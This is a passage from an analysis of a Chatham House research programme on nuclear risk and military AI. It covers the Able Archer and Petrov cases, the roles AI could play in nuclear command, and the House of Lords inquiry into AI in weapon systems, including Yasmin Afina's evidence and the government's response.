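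Intuition works best when it rests on long experience, as Petrov's did after he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. The paper's American example is less straightforward. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces went on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer, advised his commander not to respond in kind. A presidential review later concluded that he had acted on instinct. Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known what he later learned about the Soviet alert. So the right decision may have depended on missing information, and a better warning system might have given him a reason to escalate.

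Historians dispute how close Able Archer came to causing a war, and Simon Miles has called it "the war scare that wasn't". Unal and colleagues set the dispute aside as "not pertinent". That is a mistake, because if war was never likely, nobody's intuition can have averted it. Their neuroscience is also weak in places, especially where they assign logic to the left half of the brain and intuition to the right.

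Unal and colleagues give better practical advice. They want duty officers to learn about their own biases, rehearse crises mentally as surgeons rehearse operations, and have more than one chain of command to report to. They also propose risk reduction centres linking nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. Russia and Norway had no such link when a Norwegian research rocket caused an alarm in 1995, and still had none in 2022. They recommend that nuclear experts work with mathematical modellers, as climate and health officials do, to help governments compare policies in advance. They do not build a model themselves or suggest that a president should consult one while missiles are in flight.

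On AI, they expect more automation and insist that people must oversee it and understand its limits. Programmers cannot foresee every situation, and a system trained in one environment may fail in another. A footnote cites a 2019 volume from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, for a detailed treatment.

Chatham House's follow-up of 6 December 2023, *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, applied behavioural science to overconfidence, miscommunication, errors in carrying out policy and public engagement. Marion Messmer, who led it, then wrote a short magazine article, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), about the risks of building AI into nuclear decision-making. According to the magazine's picture caption, AI could help prevent a nuclear conflict if "carefully controlled". The programme has published three long studies of human error and one of hacking, but none of AI in nuclear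 command.

### Launching, advising and filtering

AI could play three different parts in a nuclear decision, and the programme's papers give them unequal attention.

| Part played by AI | What the software does | Treatment in the papers | Does the Biden–Xi statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching | Decides to fire | Unal and Lewis warn briefly against handing over decisions | Yes |
| Advising | Predicts the enemy's moves or ranks a leader's options | Very little in the long studies | No |
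| Filtering | Classifies sensor readings as an attack or a false alarm | The 2018 paper on forged data; the 2022 paper on Petrov | No |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, treats this as evidence of a growing international consensus. But as RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* points out, the commitment covers only decisions to use the weapons and leaves open the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications. A House of Lords committee had wanted to prohibit AI throughout that system.

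Suppose one program classifies a reading as an incoming attack, another offers the president three responses that exclude waiting, and the president picks one. Both countries would have kept their word, even though software had shaped what the president believed and which choices seemed available. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of such limited options, and of commanders having less time to question them. AI-supported targeting in conventional war raises the same problem.

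The statement also does not specify which people keep control, or how many. RSIS (2025) notes that power in China has become so concentrated around Xi that the scientists and engineers who used to urge restraint may no longer have much influence.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the worst fear, a machine launching nuclear weapons, was never realistic, because their use will always be a political decision that governments will not hand over. It also cites a provision in the US defence act for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop. The argument is convincing about launching but much less reassuring about advice and warnings, because leaders who would never give up the decision may gladly accept AI's help in making it.

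### Could AI buy time?

There is a good case for accepting some of that help. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain brings opportunities as well as risks, according to a follow-up in War on the Rocks. The programme's own cases support their argument. Software that compared satellite and radar data in seconds could have spared Brzezinski his first two telephone calls, and Petrov might have been able to use it to see at once that his satellites were facing the sun. Faster analysis is also one way to "buy time", which Lewis and colleagues wanted above all.

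There are two problems with this. First, no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so designers would have to train and test a warning system on simulations, missile tests and false alarms. Second, governments may not use the extra minutes to think. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence body, observes that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons are already shortening the time between detection and response. If armed forces react by planning to respond faster, they will lose the minutes that AI saves.

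The case is therefore strongest for software that can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise one. It might dismiss a real attack, but a country whose submarines could still retaliate can tolerate that mistake far more easily than starting a war by accident.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, October 2025) assesses risks to nuclear command, as well as risks from AI's effect on countries' ability to strike back after an attack and from non-nuclear weapons that use AI. The programme's long papers hardly touch the last two. If AI helped one country find another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, before it lost them. This could happen even with accurate warnings and a human in charge of every launch.

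## What governments and the UN have taken up

The programme's researchers address much of their advice to governments and the UN, and four things might be taken as evidence that officials listened. An official body may invite a researcher to speak, which shows only that it wants to hear her. It may cite a paper, which shows that someone there knew of it. It may adopt a recommendation, which is what the researcher wants, but her influence is hardest to prove in this case because other people have usually recommended the same thing and officials may already have decided to do it. Or it may hire the researcher, who brings her knowledge but stops working for the programme.

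The House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems is a good test of whether the UK government took up the programme's work, because Parliament published the evidence and the government responded to every recommendation.

### The hearing

Yasmin Afina gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee as a research associate at Chatham House on 30 March 2023, in the inquiry's second session. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI and Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office appeared alongside her. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records her testimony.

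She began by asking the Lords to look beyond weapons. Armed forces also use AI in software for strategic decisions and for intelligence throughout the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, later told her this answer had encouraged him to ask about systems that are not weapons but enable killing. She gave the example of a program at America's National Security Agency that searched mobile phone data for people who moved around like al-Qaeda couriers and picked out an Al Jazeera journalist.

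Afina listed four benefits that military AI could bring if it worked as intended. It could give commanders a fuller picture by combining live battlefield data with past records, improve intelligence collection, run realistic simulations for training and planning, and speed up urgent decisions, especially nuclear ones.

Her four risks concerned people as much as software. Hype and the word "intelligence" encourage false assumptions about what a program can do. Competition distorts people's sense of risk, and she thought it had perhaps led Google and Microsoft to release products too early. New software also has to fit into existing command systems, whose users may not understand it. The fourth risk was technical: biased algorithms, poor training data and results that nobody can explain.

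The day before the hearing, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in developing systems like ChatGPT. Afina approved of the letter's aims but thought six months far too short, because lawyers, ethicists and parliamentarians had worked on the same problems for years without solving them. She preferred "slow AI", in which developers take time to test their systems and build in legal and ethical standards.

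Lord Lisvane, the chair, called this "pie in the sky", because the people putting huge resources into AI had no interest in slowing down. Afina conceded that it might not suit them commercially, but said they also had reputations to protect and might face criminal liability if they skipped proper checks. Lisvane replied that this would persuade them only if it affected their profits, and he could not see how it would. She answered that regulation could play a role there.

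Lisvane made the stronger argument in the exchange. Liability slows a company down only if somebody can enforce it, so Afina's answer implies that slow AI needs a regulator, and the hard part is deciding what the regulator should do.

A few minutes later she gave a partial answer, saying that Chatham House was exploring how the US Food and Drug Administration's approach could apply to AI. A developer would release an AI system in stages, auditors would keep watching for side effects, and the system could come off the market if things went wrong. She did not say which of the institute's teams was working on this, so it may not have been the programme's idea.

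The analogy with drug trials suits targeting software better than autonomous weapons. Just as a drug company starts with small trials, an army could run a new program alongside its analysts for months and compare the two sets of targets without attacking anything on the program's advice. But the first real use of an autonomous weapon is an attack, and the people it might unintentionally harm have not volunteered.

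Afina also described how one company tries to keep people in control. A pop-up in its targeting software freezes all decisions until an operator confirms whether the target is lawful. But an operator can click through without checking, so the pop-up looks inadequate after the strike on the school in Minab, in which some staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

When Lord Fairfax asked for a single recommendation for Britain, Afina chose "compliance by design". She wanted developers to deal with law and ethics from the start of a project, when changes are easiest.

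### From evidence to recommendations

Afina was one of many people who gave evidence to the committee. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars, a British group that campaigns against armed drones. The committee published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations. The Ministry of Defence answered each of them in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

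| Subject | Afina, March 2023 | Committee, December 2023 | Government, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Include targeting and decision-making software | Mainly autonomous weapons | Promises human control of "AI-enabled military systems" in general |
| Law and ethics in design | Her single recommendation | Human control and ethical principles from design onwards | Accepted |
| Operators | Users may not understand the software | Train them to know its limits and override it | Accepted, with a small qualification |
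| Checks after release | Release in stages, audit constantly | Regular independent audits | Will retest after significant changes; no promise of regular independent audits |
| International rules | Existing law covers AI but needs clarifying; a treaty would be very difficult | Swift agreement on an international instrument | Existing law is effective |
| AI in nuclear command | Speed is a possible benefit, with risks; no call for a ban | Lead efforts to prohibit it | Human political control, but no ban |

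The committee agreed with Afina on many points, but it also agreed with other witnesses. Ovink wanted developers to act responsibly throughout a system's life. Boulanin said that designers could limit the types of target a weapon may engage, and that a weapon that learned during a mission would need retesting before its next one. Palantir, the maker of Maven, also asked the Lords in written evidence to consider autonomy in a wider operational context. The committee's list of 36 items omits Afina's most distinctive idea, release in stages, and would probably look much the same if she had not appeared.

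Her request to look beyond weapons had little effect at first. When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, said it had considered only lethal weapons because its time was limited. But several peers raised targeting software in the debate, citing reports that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza, with about 20 seconds' consideration for each (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*). Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers what they thought such systems meant for international humanitarian law. The news from Gaza seems to have influenced the peers more than the expert evidence had a year earlier.

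The source of the committee's proposed definition of a fully autonomous weapon is easier to trace. The definition ends with the words "without further intervention by an operator", which also appear in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Palantir had recommended that directive to the committee as a model, and Boulanin had suggested something similar. Afina did not offer a definition, and when Lord Grocott asked her to name an existing weapon that met one, she gave examples of other military software instead.

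Inviting experts also does not mean agreeing with them. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who sat on the committee, complained in the debate that some expert witnesses were "technical doom-mongers". He thought others made a living by turning a practical problem of managing the battlefield into an ethical puzzle, but he did not name anyone.

### What the government accepted and refused

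The government accepted a lot, but much of it was already policy. It agreed that people must keep control throughout a system's life, and pointed to papers it had submitted to the UN talks in 2018 and 2020. It agreed to train operators properly, and pointed to a 2022 strategy in which it had promised to look into licensing them. Its ethical principles for military AI also date from 2022. The papers, strategy and principles all came before Afina's evidence and the committee's report, so neither can have caused them.

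The clearest progress has been on the ministry's AI ethics panel, a group of outside experts and officials who advise on policy. The committee wanted the ministry to publish the panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, along with a yearly report. The ministry promised to publish the membership and terms of reference, and the minutes of six meetings. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) now lists the members publicly. The committee was only partly responsible for this, because the ministry said it was already working on transparency. Afina had not raised the matter at the hearing.

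The panel also offers a case with much better evidence of adoption. Boulanin told the Lords that Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, had coined the term "meaningful human control". The ministry now uses that phrase for its own commitment, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 sat on the panel. The ministry may understand the words more loosely than the campaigners do, but the distinctive phrase can be traced from a known author to an official text, and Afina's evidence can't be traced in a comparable way.

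The government refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. It feared that campaigners would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that the ban might cover a system merely because it could act alone, even if its operators never allowed it to. This is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted ban but a weaker one to having a definition at all, since a state that will not define the term has less say over how others define it. Lord Browne cited the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, a member of the ministry's own ethics panel, who had warned the inquiry that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

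On international rules, the government's position was closer to Afina's than the committee's was. She had been wary of calling existing law insufficient, because that would imply there were gaps to exploit. She thought states should clarify how the law applies, through a treaty, non-binding rules or both. The government considered existing humanitarian law effective and did not commit itself to a new treaty. But it had said so in its own evidence to the committee, and it gave no sign of having taken the view from her. The CCW's members decided in November 2026 to continue talks, so the committee's "swift agreement" has not been reached.

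The recommendation to prohibit AI in nuclear command did not come from Afina, who had named faster nuclear decisions as a potential advantage. In evidence published by UK Parliament, another witness expressed views closer to those in the programme's nuclear papers. The witness wanted leaders to have accurate information and as much time as possible to decide, and warned that an attacker could use AI to fake an early warning. Many people who study nuclear weapons share these concerns, so the witness did not necessarily take them from Chatham House.

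Lisvane acknowledged in the debate that AI could improve early warning and protect nuclear systems from hackers. He still favoured prohibition because AI would leave less time for decisions and people might treat a statistical correlation as a fact. The government promised only that human political control of British nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That promise leaves the same gap as the later statement by Biden and Xi.

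Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers". Lord Mitchell, another member of the committee, called it tepid and in places wrong. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) said the committee's conclusions, coming from members of Britain's political and security establishment, were "hardly radical". That may help explain why the government could accept so many of them without changing its policy. In October 2026 Georgia Cole of the programme was still calling for mandatory testing and more openness, more than two years after the government agreed that testing must be rigorous and that it had more to do on transparency.

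The committee had one modest effect on Parliament. In a later Commons inquiry into AI in defence, MPs chose not to repeat the Lords' work on autonomous weapons and concentrated on Britain's ability to develop and use the technology, according to their report.

The ministry thanked everyone who had given evidence but named no individual witness, and its six footnotes cite only government documents. This is weak evidence against influence, because a ministry replying to a committee has little reason to credit witnesses.

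### Back to Geneva

Afina has since returned to UNIDIR, which by 2024 had published her study *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. In 2025 she was second of the six authors on its submission on military AI, a ten-step plan for states. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, addresses countries' disagreement about what "military" means, which the Lords had not needed to consider. Some countries use their armed forces only to fight, while others also send them to police borders, combat organised crime or deliver medical supplies.

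The paper sorts these activities into armed conflict, other operations that require force, support for national security, and assistance such as search and rescue. It acknowledges that an operation can fall into more than one category, or move into armed conflict as the violence increases. The first category matters most to lawyers, because international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. The same software might pick out suspicious boats in a war and on a peacetime border patrol, but the rules for acting on its results would differ. According to the paper, states don't need a single definition before they can negotiate.

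Afina and her five co-authors want the UN to host regular talks on military AI, regional bodies to write guidelines suited to local conditions, and governments to review the legality of their systems repeatedly and train the people who use them. UNIDIR's advice does not bind any state. Some of these proposals resemble what Afina told the Lords, but they may have come from her co-authors or from UNIDIR's earlier work, which covered AI in military decision-making as early as 2020. The notes to the first two chapters refer to UN and government documents and to UNIDIR's own studies, including Afina's. The plan is good evidence that a former member of the programme now helps to write the UN's research on the subject, but not that the UN has adopted a Chatham House paper.

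The UN has moved in the direction Afina recommended. In December 2024, 21 months after her evidence to the Lords, the General Assembly passed a resolution that widened its discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues attribute the growing interest to two initiatives outside the UN: a series of summits on responsible military AI and a political declaration on the same subject. Governments had already begun to make this change when Afina spoke in London, as the first summit had met in The Hague about six weeks earlier, in February 2023.

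Lewis and Afina had both worked for UN disarmament bodies before they joined the programme, so when Chatham House and UN researchers agree, the idea may have started at the UN as easily as at Chatham House.

Grace Cassy, an associate fellow at Chatham House, was an external reviewer on Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, according to St George's House's *AI Biographies* (2025). That role put her much closer to government policy than a witness at a hearing. But her biography does not connect her with the programme, and she is also a technology investor and a council member of another think tank, the European Council on Foreign Relations. Her appointment is therefore not evidence that the programme shaped the review.
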